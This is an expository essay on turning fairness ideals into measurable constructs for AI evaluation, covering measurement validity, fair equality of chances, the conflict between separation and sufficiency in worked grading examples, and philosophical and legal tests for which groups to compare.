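# Turning Fairness Ideals into Measurable Constructs

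## From a vague ideal to a definition that can be measured

Organizations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence often commit themselves to broad fairness goals. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) gives treating people equitably and eliminating toxic language as examples of the goals from which an evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce open-ended text or images) usually starts. Two people can agree on what a system's outputs contain and still disagree about whether it met such a goal, because they mean different things by "equitable" or "toxic". Someone therefore has to choose a meaning and define it in terms of things people can observe before anyone can measure it. Many of the candidate meanings come from moral philosophy. The method for defining one precisely comes mostly from the social sciences,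 where researchers have spent decades trying to measure intelligence, ideology and democracy.

### Constructs

A construct is something that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status. Height needs only a ruler, though even here the person holding it has decisions to make: whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right quantity at all for someone who uses a wheelchair. After that, the remaining problem is error. Each reading is the true height plus some error,

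ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height, ĥₙ the nth reading and εₙ the error in that reading. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on h. That condition can fail, and it can fail unevenly across groups. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so an average of self-reports would exaggerate the difference between them.

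Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education, occupation and the like. Each choice carries an assumption about how the observable measure relates to the construct. Using income alone would underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings. Measuring her income more accurately would not help, because the error comes from the assumed link between income and status. Measures of income can also rest on faulty assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach cite the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a rolling one-month window. If two monthly paychecks of £1,000 arrived on March 30 and April 29, both could fall inside a single window. The system would add them correctly but treat the £2,000 total as the claimant's monthly wage and reduce the benefit.

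Fairness is a construct in this sense. An AI system outputs words, scores, approvals and refusals, and an evaluator needs some account of what fairness is to judge from these whether the system is fair. People disagree about what fairness is more deeply than they disagree about what socioeconomic status is, which is why philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are about values, even though they look mathematical, and that conducting them in mathematical terms excludes the people the systems affect most.

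### Four levels, from idea to score

Political scientists had similar trouble with democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed a four-level scheme that AI evaluation researchers have since borrowed. The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to an idea. For democracy, that range includes free elections, civil liberties, majority rule and, for some, a degree of social equality. The second level is the systematized concept, one explicit formulation a researcher adopts for a particular study. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, for example, defined democracy as a procedure for choosing governments and deliberately left out what those governments go on to do. The third level consists of the scoring procedures, and the fourth consists of the scores themselves.

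Researchers move down the levels by defining the concept, building a scoring procedure and applying it to cases. They move back up when the scores look wrong. For example, some civilian governments in Central and South America won reasonably free elections while the military kept control of whole areas of policy. Measures based on a purely procedural definition of democracy could give these countries high scores, which specialists found hard to believe. Several of them amended the definition to require that an elected government actually have the power to rule.

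The levels also help to distinguish between complaints about a measure. In an example from Adcock and Collier, someone objects to a democracy index that gives Mexico before 2000 a score of 5 out of 10. The objector may think that the score doesn't fit the index's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Adcock and Collier reserve "validity" for the relation between the scores and the systematized concept, and treat disputes about the definition as a separate matter, because a background concept with five competing meanings could yield five different answers to whether a measure is valid.

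*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scheme to generative AI. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments (classifiers, annotation guidelines, scoring rules, procedures for adding up results) and the measurements. Four processes connect them. Systematization narrows the background concept into an explicit definition, and operationalization builds instruments from that definition. Application runs the instruments on data. Interrogation tests whether the instruments and their results are valid before anyone relies on them.

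Adcock and Collier used "indicator" for either a variable or the procedure for scoring it. Wallach and colleagues use it only for the variable, which records one observable sign of the concept. They treat indicators as part of the definition and the procedures for finding their values as part of the instruments.

### What to measure, and how

In systematization, an evaluator decides what to measure and why. This stage is complete when there is a list of indicators and a rule for combining their values into a measurement of the concept. Hiring annotators or training a classifier comes later, in operationalization, when the evaluator decides how to measure. If people will label the outputs, the evaluator has to decide whether they should be linguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. The evaluator then has to write guidelines with examples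 and counterexamples, run pilot studies to find ambiguities, and write the code that adds up the labels.

Keeping the two steps apart makes measurement more rigorous, and a less obvious benefit is that more people can take part. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a shorter forerunner of the 2025 paper, compares an understanding of hate speech as speech that promotes violence with one of it as speech that denies vulnerable social groups their basic standing. A policymaker, or a member of one of those groups, can read both descriptions and say which one a platform ought to measure, and why. If the developers had gone straight to a classifier, they would still have chosen between the two, but the choice would be in the labeling instructions and training data, where few people besides engineers would know how to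 look for it.

The separation makes this kind of participation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that a team can use their framework without consulting any outsiders, though they advise against that when the stakes are high. The steps also don't follow a neat order. Teams discover that an indicator takes too many resources to measure and go back to revise the definition. Such revisions are normal. They can also let convenience reshape an ideal, though a written definition at least leaves a record of the change.

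*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

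A benchmark can define a concept and still leave it too vague to measure consistently. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, offer general definitions of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers. Wallach and colleagues point out that these definitions leave open whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so each worker had to decide. When workers decide differently, their labels describe different concepts, which the benchmark combines into one score.

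This is largely because a full definition takes a lot of work, including reading the relevant literature, consulting the people affected, and setting criteria for borderline cases. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write a first draft. They had OpenAI's o3, since overtaken by newer models, write structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and they put existing academic definitions into the same format for comparison. One expert graded each concept. For hate-based rhetoric, all three specifications, including the one from the academic source, scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, although the AI drafts drew finer distinctions. The experts noted several defects, including a circular entry that defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity.

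The study had only two graders, both co-authors, so it provides little evidence about how good AI is at this work. The low marks for the academic definitions are still interesting. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these definitions were not written for this format, and a definition that works well enough in an article may still leave an annotator guessing.

### The measurement sentence

A concept is only one part of a measurement task. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evaluators state every task by filling in a sentence: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. One of its examples is measuring the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in a conversational search system's outputs (instances) from its current US deployment (population).

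Most criticism of AI evaluation has focused on the concept, but a careless choice of population, instances or amount can also spoil the result. If evaluators want to know how often ordinary users meet stereotypes but sample from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, they will greatly overestimate the figure. What each instance includes also matters. An annotator who sees only a system's reply may label it as stereotyping, then change the label on learning that the user was a teacher who had asked for common stereotypes to discuss in class. For the amount, Chouldechova and colleagues advise evaluators to name the target quantity first, such as the share of all replies that contain a stereotype, and then choose a formula for estimating it from a sample. Ordinary statistical methods can then be used to calculate the margin of error.

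They acknowledge that the sentence doesn't help decide whether a task is worth doing or what anyone should do with the answer. Truong and colleagues put an unfairness concept in the second blank and treat the completed sentence as the start of systematization. The word in that blank may still be as vague as the original goal.

### An example: reference letters

Suppose a company gives its managers an AI system that turns their notes into draft reference letters for departing employees. The company has promised that the system will treat women and men equitably, and its evaluators fill in the sentence as "measure the average size of any inequitable treatment of women and men in draft letters from all the requests managers make in a year."

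The evaluators agree with little trouble to count the specific achievements each letter mentions, on the assumption that employers give weight to these. They would count "raised regional sales by a fifth" but not "a pleasure to work with." They cannot agree on which letters to compare. One group proposes a notes definition, under which treatment is equitable if women and men whose managers supplied equally detailed notes get letters with equally many achievements. The other group proposes a performance definition, which instead compares women and men who did equally good work.

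That year 100 men and 100 women leave, all with the same performance rating. Managers wrote detailed notes about 70 of the men and 40 of the women, and sparse notes about the others. The counts, invented like the rest of the example, are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed notes | 70 letters, 5 achievements each | 40 letters, 5 achievements each |
| Sparse notes | 30 letters, 2 achievements each | 60 letters, 2 achievements each |
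| Average over all letters | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The system passes under the notes definition, with a gap of zero in both rows. It fails under the performance definition, because women's letters contain about a fifth fewer achievements than those of men with the same rating. Both results come from the same letters and the same indicator, so the disagreement is due to the definitions, and better annotators or a larger sample would not reduce it.

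Both definitions are defensible. A defender of the notes definition can argue that the system has no access to what a manager left out, and that making up achievements to close the gap would be worse than leaving it open. A defender of the performance definition can respond that a prospective employer sees only the letter, and that the company is responsible for the whole process, including its managers' part. The company has nothing to fix under the notes definition, but under the performance definition it might have the system ask managers for missing achievements before drafting, which would not require changing the writing model.

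The evaluators also took several things for granted. They compared women with men, but could have compared older employees with younger ones, or native English speakers with everyone else. They measured treatment by counting achievements, so a system that called men brilliant and women kind would have passed under both definitions if it listed the same number of achievements for each. They also did not specify which harm concerned them. A weaker letter can keep someone from getting a job. A letter that praises a woman only for her warmth may also demean her, whether or not she gets the job, and counting achievements would not measure that harm.

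Truong and colleagues ask designers to identify the relevant harm or benefit, the factors that justify unequal treatment, and the socially salient factors that should make no difference. They warn that the answers depend on one another, so designers will need to keep revisiting them. Separating the treatment from the harm it causes gives evaluators four questions to answer: which groups to compare, what counts as treating them alike or differently, what (if anything) justifies a difference, and which harms or benefits are at stake.

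## The parts of a fairness claim: group, outcome and justification

The evaluators in the reference-letter example agreed on which groups to compare and which benefit to count, but not on what justifies a difference between two letters. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) proposes a principle with a separate variable for each of these choices. Fair equality of chances holds that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of their group. Both sides could accept this principle and still disagree about the letters, but they would know that their disagreement was about the justification variable.

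### Justifier, group, utility and luck

The justifier, J, measures how strong a person's claim to a benefit is, which might depend on need, effort, contribution or a right. Loi and colleagues call it "desert*", with an asterisk because the word is a placeholder and need not mean desert in the ordinary sense. The principle doesn't specify J, so whoever applies it needs a view about which outcomes would be just.

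G is the person's group. The group must be socially salient, meaning that perceived membership shapes social interaction across many settings, and the trait that marks it must not itself justify unequal outcomes in the case at hand. Utility, U, is the advantage or disadvantage that a person gets from the procedure. It can be well-being, money, a resource or an opportunity.

Luck is anything else that changes U. Suppose courts acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. Every innocent person they convict suffers an injustice. But birth dates have no bearing on how people treat one another, so Loi and colleagues count the difference as bad luck, which a fair procedure may contain. What they rule out is luck that favors one socially salient group over another:

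E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for all groups g and g′ and every level j

Here E(U | g, j) is the expected (average) utility for members of group g whose justifier has the value j. The condition compares only people at the same level of J, so utility may rise with J, and normally should.

In the reference-letter example, U is the number of achievements in a letter. The condition holds if J is the detail of the manager's notes. It fails if J is the performance rating, because everyone has the same rating but men's letters contain more achievements on average.

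### Fair procedures with unjust results

Loi and colleagues use "just" for outcomes and "fair" for procedures. Their principle covers what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedures, which are meant to produce a result that people can define in advance but sometimes fail to. A criminal trial is meant to convict all and only the guilty, but some innocent people go to prison. An election is not an imperfect procedure, because there is no correct winner before the vote. If every unjust outcome made a procedure unfair, all imperfect procedures would be unfair, and we could not use "unfair" to distinguish a court that errs mostly against one race from one that errs haphazardly.

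A procedure can have either property without the other. A lottery satisfies the condition for any choice of groups, since nobody's group affects their chances. But it ignores J, so many people end up with benefits or burdens they have no claim to. Conversely, a procedure can make few mistakes overall but make nearly all of them at the expense of one group.

Loi and colleagues offer the condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A procedure that meets it might still be unfair for reasons unconnected with outcomes, such as denying people a say they are entitled to. A procedure can also achieve equality by serving everyone badly, as in the lottery example. They suggest exploring a "maximin" version, which would select the procedure that does best by the worst-off group among people with equal claims.

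They justify caring about groups at all by appealing to intuition. Suppose courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. They argue that the gap seems unfair in at least one respect, and that it still seems unfair to someone who learns that race did not cause it, provided that whatever did cause it is reliably associated with race. They acknowledge that they have no deeper argument, so a reader who thinks fairness is owed only to individuals can reject their case for considering groups.

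### A grader with equal accuracy and unequal results

Their main example adapts a case from Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). An algorithm grades 303 exam papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and a perfect independent check establishes which. The grade a paper deserves is its true label.

| | Buddhists | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
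| True A, graded A | 2 | 200 |
| True B, graded A | 1 | 100 |
| True A, graded B | 100 | 1 |
| True B, graded B | 200 | 2 |

Sufficiency means that among people given the same decision, true labels do not depend on group. The grades in this example satisfy it. Of the papers with an A, two of the three by Buddhists and 200 of the 300 by Muslims deserve it. Of the papers with a B, 200 of the 300 by Buddhists and two of the three by Muslims deserve it. Each grade is therefore right two thirds of the time in both groups.

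Among papers that deserve an A, 2 of 102 by Buddhists get one (about 2%), compared with 200 of 201 by Muslims (more than 99%). Among papers that deserve a B, 200 of 201 by Buddhists get a B, while 100 of 102 by Muslims get an A by mistake. Separation requires that decisions not depend on group among people with the same true label, so this grader violates it about as badly as possible.

To apply fair equality of chances, let J be the true quality of the paper and U the value of the grade. Following Loi and colleagues, count an A as 1 and a B as 0.5. The expected utility of a student with a true A paper is then

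Buddhists: (2 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 102 ≈ 0.51

Muslims: (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 201 ≈ 0.998

The condition fails by a wide margin. It also fails for true B papers, where the figures are about 0.50 and 0.99. A Muslim student with a B paper can expect almost twice as much from this grader as a Buddhist student with an A paper.

### Why one grader cannot satisfy both criteria

Suppose a second grader correctly marks two thirds of the true A papers and two thirds of the true B papers in both groups. It makes as many mistakes as the first grader, 101 per group, so its outcomes are no more just if we simply count wrong grades. But it satisfies separation, and therefore fair equality of chances as interpreted above.

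| | Buddhists | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| True A, graded A | 68 | 134 |
| True B, graded A | 67 | 34 |
| True A, graded B | 34 | 67 |
| True B, graded B | 134 | 68 |

Sufficiency no longer holds, because an A is now correct for 68 of the 135 Buddhists who received one (about 50%) and 134 of the 168 Muslims (about 80%). An employer who knew this would have reason to trust an A less from a Buddhist student than from a Muslim student.

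The trouble comes from the base rates, the shares of each group's papers that truly deserve an A. These are about a third for Buddhists and two thirds for Muslims. Call a group's base rate p. Let t be the share of its true A papers that get an A, and f the share of its true B papers that get an A by mistake. Among the papers graded A, the odds that one deserves it are

p/(1 − p) × t/f

Separation gives t and f the same values in both groups. Sufficiency also requires the odds that a paper graded A deserved it to be the same. If p differs, these odds can match only when t or f is zero. For papers graded B, the odds that one deserved an A are p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/(1 − f), which can match only when t or f is one. Both conditions are met only if the grader is always right (t = 1, f = 0) or always wrong (t = 0, f = 1). Erman, Furendal and Möller's *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* accordingly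 names imperfect prediction and unequal base rates as two background conditions for the conflict. A perfect grader satisfies both criteria automatically. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both, but an imperfect grader may still fail one or the other.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black people high-risk at almost twice the rate of white people. Its defenders pointed out that a given COMPAS score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both observations were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes how computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool cannot achieve both kinds of parity when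 the groups reoffend at different rates.

### Choosing between the criteria

Loi and colleagues argue that separation and sufficiency are both special cases of their principle, each based on different assumptions about what justifies an outcome and what benefits people.

| Criterion | Justifier J | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | True label | Decision |
| Sufficiency | Decision | True label |

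The derivation is a substitution. Write Y for the true label and D for the decision, each either 0 or 1. The average of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Putting Y for J and D for U therefore turns the general condition into

P(D = 1 | g, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | g′, Y = y)

which is separation. Swapping D and Y gives sufficiency. Valuing the grades at 1 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0 changes the scale and leaves the comparison as it was.

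Separation fits a city that predicts which children will leave school early and gives them cash to stay. Suppose the just outcome is that all and only the children who would otherwise leave get the money. Leaving school is then the justifier and cash the benefit. The chance of receiving cash should not depend on race among children who leave, or among those who stay. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that if Black children leave school early more often, the Black children whom the city turns down will be more likely to drop out than the white children it turns down. They respond that violating either criterion has some counterintuitive result, and that a reasoned account of justifiers and benefits is the best available basis for deciding which result to accept.

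The example also has a practical weakness. If the money prevents a child from dropping out, that child's records look the same as those of a child who never needed help. Loi and colleagues note the general problem that predictions can change what they predict, but leave it to others.

To illustrate sufficiency, they imagine a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those with a low predicted risk of a fatal crash. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea about the moral weight of warnings, they suppose that drivers who race against the company's advice have a weaker claim to survive than those it advised to race. The recommendation is now the justifier, and survival is the benefit. Among drivers who received the same recommendation, the risk of death should not vary by group.

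Loi and colleagues call this moral theory ad hoc, which seems right. It also fits poorly with their definition of a justifier as independent of the procedure, since a recommendation is the procedure's output. Insurance, which they mention in passing, is a more ordinary candidate: people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims regardless of group.

Often neither reading will fit. Suppose employers learn that the A grades the second grader gives are less reliable for Buddhists, and discount them. An A is then worth less to a Buddhist student, so equal chances of an A no longer bring equal utility, and fair equality of chances fails even though separation still holds. Loi and colleagues expect such cases to be common and don't regard that as a defect, because learning that neither criterion is relevant would also be useful. Testing is also limited because evaluators can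 usually check separation and sufficiency only after the true labels have come in, and those labels may be biased.

### Equal averages and equal distributions

Grades and bail decisions take a few fixed values. A generative system's outputs can help or harm people to many different degrees, and two groups can then have the same average while faring quite differently. The version that Truong and colleagues propose for generative AI is accordingly about whole distributions:

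F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of harm or benefit that the system produces, s and s′ are any two values of the morally arbitrary factors (corresponding to G), and d is the level of the factors that justify a difference (corresponding to J).

A different batch of reference letters might cover 100 women and 100 men with the same performance rating. Every woman's letter lists four achievements, while half the men's letters list two and the other half list six. Both groups average four, so the condition on averages holds. An employer who interviews only candidates whose letters list at least five achievements will interview half the men and none of the women. An employer who instead discards letters with fewer than three will eliminate half the men and none of the women. The two groups' distributions differ, and which group loses depends on how employers use the letters.

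Averages would have been enough if the evaluators had defined the benefit as getting an interview. That outcome is either 0 or 1, so its average determines its distribution. This is why the grading example comes out the same under both versions. The difference is also smaller than it looks in the literature, because Loi and colleagues use expected values in their main text but state their principle in terms of distributions in the technical appendix.

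The stricter version requires more judgment from the evaluator. Two samples of generated text almost never have identical distributions, so someone has to decide how to measure the distance between them and how much distance matters. One existing metric, Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, measures the distance in sentiment. In Truong and colleagues' example, a model completes the sentence "My friend is a baker and we…" 50 times, then does the same for an accountant. A classifier scores how positive each completion is, and the metric is the distance between the two sets of scores. The metric doesn't specify an acceptable distance. Truong and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for each context, since a rate of offensive replies that could be acceptable in a general-purpose assistant might be unacceptable in a mental health chatbot.

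### Group averages and individual chances

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery provides some equality by giving each the same chance. The philosopher Sune Holm argued that statistical criteria apply this idea to algorithms. On his account, equal false positive rates give people with equal claims, such as defendants who would not reoffend, equal chances of release. But the formula only requires equal rates across groups, which is less than the word "chances" suggests.

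Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the criteria only equalize ratios within groups. Most algorithms return the same answer every time for the same data, so a given person's chance of a mistake is, for practical purposes, either zero or one. The second grader gives an A to two thirds of the Buddhist papers that deserve one. If it graded the same papers again, the same 34 students would miss out, so none of them ever had a two-thirds chance of an A. Castro and Loi add that Black women can still have worse prospects when rates are equal for women and men, and for Black and white people.

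The reply also applies to fair equality of chances, since E(U | g, j) is a group average too. Loi, who co-wrote both papers, accepts this. He and his colleagues concede that their principle compares generic members of groups, and argue that Broome's standard is too demanding to explain the statistical measures people actually use. Under their principle, Buddhist students have a complaint when a grading algorithm does worse by Buddhists, but a student who loses out because it misreads an unusual writing style has none, unless that style is tied to a salient group. Castro and Loi suggest that equal chances for "statistical individuals", in the sense of "the average American", might still have moral weight, but say that much work remains to show it.

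### Coins and rooms

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to refute nearly all statistical criteria with one example. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes into one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. In his worked case, room A has twelve coins labeled 0.75 and eight labeled 0.125, while room B has ten labeled 0.6 and ten labeled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

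| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of these, predicted heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| People whose coin lands tails, predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |

Although the base rates are equal, separation fails, and so does sufficiency for the yes-or-no predictions, because room B has more close calls. Of eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups survives. It requires that, in each group, the share of people who turn out positive at any given risk score equals that score.

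Long, whose grading example Loi and colleagues adapted, also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Loi and colleagues respond that the groups in Hedden's and Long's examples are not socially salient. A fair algorithm can violate separation between rooms, but it may still be true that no fair algorithm violates it between races. Hedden anticipated part of this objection. He grants that rooms have no history of oppression, but answers that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. That answer works against a criterion meant to hold for any groups, but not against a claim about salient groups only. Another reply to Hedden, summarized by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, likewise concedes that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that his example does not carry over to most automated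 decision systems in use.

The choice of justifier offers a second answer. Fair equality of chances holds if a person's claim rests on the coin's label, because people with equal claims then get the same prediction in either room. It fails only if the claim rests on how the coin lands. The label seems to be all that anyone could go by with coins, which may be why the algorithm strikes people as fair. Defendants are a harder case, because someone who would not have reoffended seems to have a claim to release whatever their risk score was.

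Some of the disagreement is also about what to evaluate. Hedden assesses predictions, while Loi and colleagues assess the decisions people make with them. Hedden accepts that a fair predictor can have bad consequences for a disadvantaged group, and that these consequences sometimes justify modifying it or no longer using it. The two sides could therefore agree on what to do about a particular tool. Calibration is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the other groups that the people it scores belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate.

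### Bias that runs through another trait

Loi and colleagues discuss a case from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) that restricting the principle to salient groups does not resolve. An algorithm makes more false positive errors for one ethnic group, but only because it does worse on young people and that group has more of them. Beigang holds that the algorithm is intuitively fair to the ethnic group, and therefore that violating separation does not show ethnic unfairness.

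Loi and colleagues give a classroom example. Suppose a grader gives an A to 90% of the older students' papers that deserve one but only 60% of the younger students', regardless of religion. If 80% of the Buddhists who write such papers are young, compared with 20% of the Muslims, then 66% of the Buddhists' deserving papers get an A, compared with 84% of the Muslims'. Loi and colleagues hold that this is unfair to Buddhists, even though religion did not influence any grade, as long as the link between age and religion is a stable feature of the society. They would not consider it unfair to Buddhists if the link were a chance imbalance in one year's class.

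In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that matching can resolve the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Matching restricts a comparison to people who are alike in other respects. If evaluators matched this grader's students on age, the gap between the religions would disappear. Whether they should do so depends on J, that is, on whether being young justifies a lower chance of an A. It plainly doesn't here, so matching on age would hide a real disadvantage for Buddhist students.

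If age groups are socially salient, the grader is unfair to the young regardless of the comparison by religion.

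## Which groups count

Few people would object to an evaluator comparing age groups, because employers, doctors and strangers all treat the old and the young differently. Left-handed people, people who speak little English and people who live far from a hospital are harder cases. An AI system could serve any of these groups worse, but nobody can compare every group. Philosophers, courts and fairness researchers use different tests to decide which groups to compare, and a system can look fair under one test and unfair under another.

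### Social salience

Fair equality of chances applies only to socially salient groups, meaning groups in which perceived membership matters across many settings. *Private Discrimination* (2006), by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out this test. Racial groups easily qualify. Groups defined by toenail length, an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry, normally do not. Groups defined by skill at making widgets do not qualify either, so a widget factory that rejects unskilled applicants does not discriminate against them in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense.

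The definition depends on perceived membership. Gay people in a homophobic society often hide their sexuality, so being gay may affect few of their dealings with others, while being perceived as gay affects many. An evaluator who follows the definition should therefore ask how others would classify a person based on their name or way of writing. That classification may differ from what the person puts on a form.

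The best argument for the test is that harm builds up when many people react to the same trait. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who prefers applicants with green eyes. The people he rejects can apply elsewhere, and if they learn the reason, they will think he is odd. Someone rejected because of race may get the same treatment from other employers and from landlords.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson rejects the salience test, arguing that it misses some cases of discrimination. On his 2015 account, a discriminator need only respond to some perceived difference between the victim and other people, so an employer who hires by hair color discriminates even in a society where hair color means nothing.

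Purely personal dislike is a harder case for Eidelson's account. The chair of a hiring committee might reject the best applicant because the two once quarreled at a conference. The chair would be treating her worse than the others because of something about her, and showing her too little respect. On Eidelson's account this could be discrimination, but that seems too broad a use of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about murder. Most murderers see some difference between their victims and other people, but we usually call a murder discriminatory only when it is connected with the victim's race, religion or the like.

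Lippert-Rasmussen's answer about the green-eyes employer, given nine years before Eidelson's book, also fits the committee chair. He grants that such behavior can be as bad as discrimination and can reflect as corrupt a character, but he doesn't call it discrimination. He also expects it to do less damage in most cases because other employers won't share the quirk. That expectation assumes that employers decide independently. If they all buy the same screening software, a quirk in the software will affect an applicant at every one of them.

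He also doesn't think that salience makes discrimination wrong. He compares racial discrimination with equally hostile treatment of anyone who has an ancestor from Inverness, and finds it very hard to see why the racial case should be worse if everything else is equal. On this view, evaluators can use salience to identify where serious harm is likely, but people in other groups may still have a complaint. Loi and colleagues need a stronger claim about salience, because they treat a court's errors against people born on even dates as mere bad luck.

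Lippert-Rasmussen himself raises the hardest case for the test. Insurers can use genetic information to "discriminate" against people with unlucky genes, who are not a salient group, or at least were not when he was writing. He suggests calling this unjust but not discriminatory, and says nothing is lost by doing so. That may be true in philosophy, but an evaluator who compared only salient groups would never check how an insurer's model treats these people.

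### Legal lists

Many evaluators start from the groups the law protects. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that 65 defined groups by legally protected characteristics. Sex appeared in 49 studies, race or ethnicity in 47 and age in 26. None compared disabled patients with others, although many laws protect disabled people. The reviewers suggest that a lack of data may partly explain this omission.

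A legal list is useful because it is public, it applies to competitors as well, and a company can look up what it must not do before it builds anything. How much a list covers depends partly on whether it is closed or open. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, which prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion, property and several others, and ends with "or other status". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses similar wording, but the European Union's anti-discrimination directives have closed lists.

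Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes how strictly the European Court of Justice has read closed lists of protected grounds. The court held that chronic sickness is not in itself a disability and that judges cannot add it as a new ground. It later held that obesity is not a separate ground, so an obese worker is protected only if the obesity counts as a disability. It also declined to create a new category for a man who said he was disadvantaged by the combination of his age and sexual orientation. An open list leaves more room, but Wachter notes that a new ground must still be comparable to the existing ones, which requires someone to determine what those have in common.

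A popular reason for protecting certain traits is that people cannot change them. This reason covers race and age but not religion, since people convert. The philosopher Bernard Boxill adds that discriminating by color would still be unjust if scientists invented a drug that changed skin color, and that refusing a driver's license to a blind person is no injustice, although the person can't choose to see. Wachter finds three other rationales in the legal literature: that the trait is irrelevant to merit, that people with the trait have a history of being oppressed, and that the group is socially salient. Each rationale supports some traits better than others, which makes it hard to extend a list of protected traits by analogy.

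Lists also reflect the conflicts of a particular country. Mahamadou and colleagues note that US frameworks leave out caste, which matters greatly in South Asia, and language and the urban-rural divide, which matter in much of Africa. The list can also vary by domain within one legal system. The EU directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers employment, while the directive on racial and ethnic origin also covers education, housing and other services. A team that reuses its hiring list for a loan system, or its American list in India, may be comparing the wrong groups.

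### Systematic disadvantage

Another way to choose the groups is by disadvantage. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes the group disadvantage view, which holds that only certain groups can be victims of discrimination: those with a history of disadvantage, those among the worst off today, or those whose members have often suffered discrimination before. The view is appealing because people who talk about sex or race discrimination usually have women or racial minorities in mind.

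The disadvantage test protects only disadvantaged groups, whereas the salience test protects any salient group, including men. A reference-letter system that worked against men would therefore be unfair to them under the salience test, but might not be under the disadvantage test. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts a similar consequence for race in the United States. He argues that racial discrimination involves prejudices that are widely shared and acted on with serious results, so it can only disadvantage members of groups that have suffered widespread denigration and exclusion.

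The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry replies that members of subordinate groups sometimes control jobs too, and that the balance of power can shift. It suggests treating discrimination against subordinate groups as the central case without ruling out discrimination against dominant groups. Evaluators can follow this advice by testing for gaps in both directions and treating a gap as more serious when it adds to an existing disadvantage.

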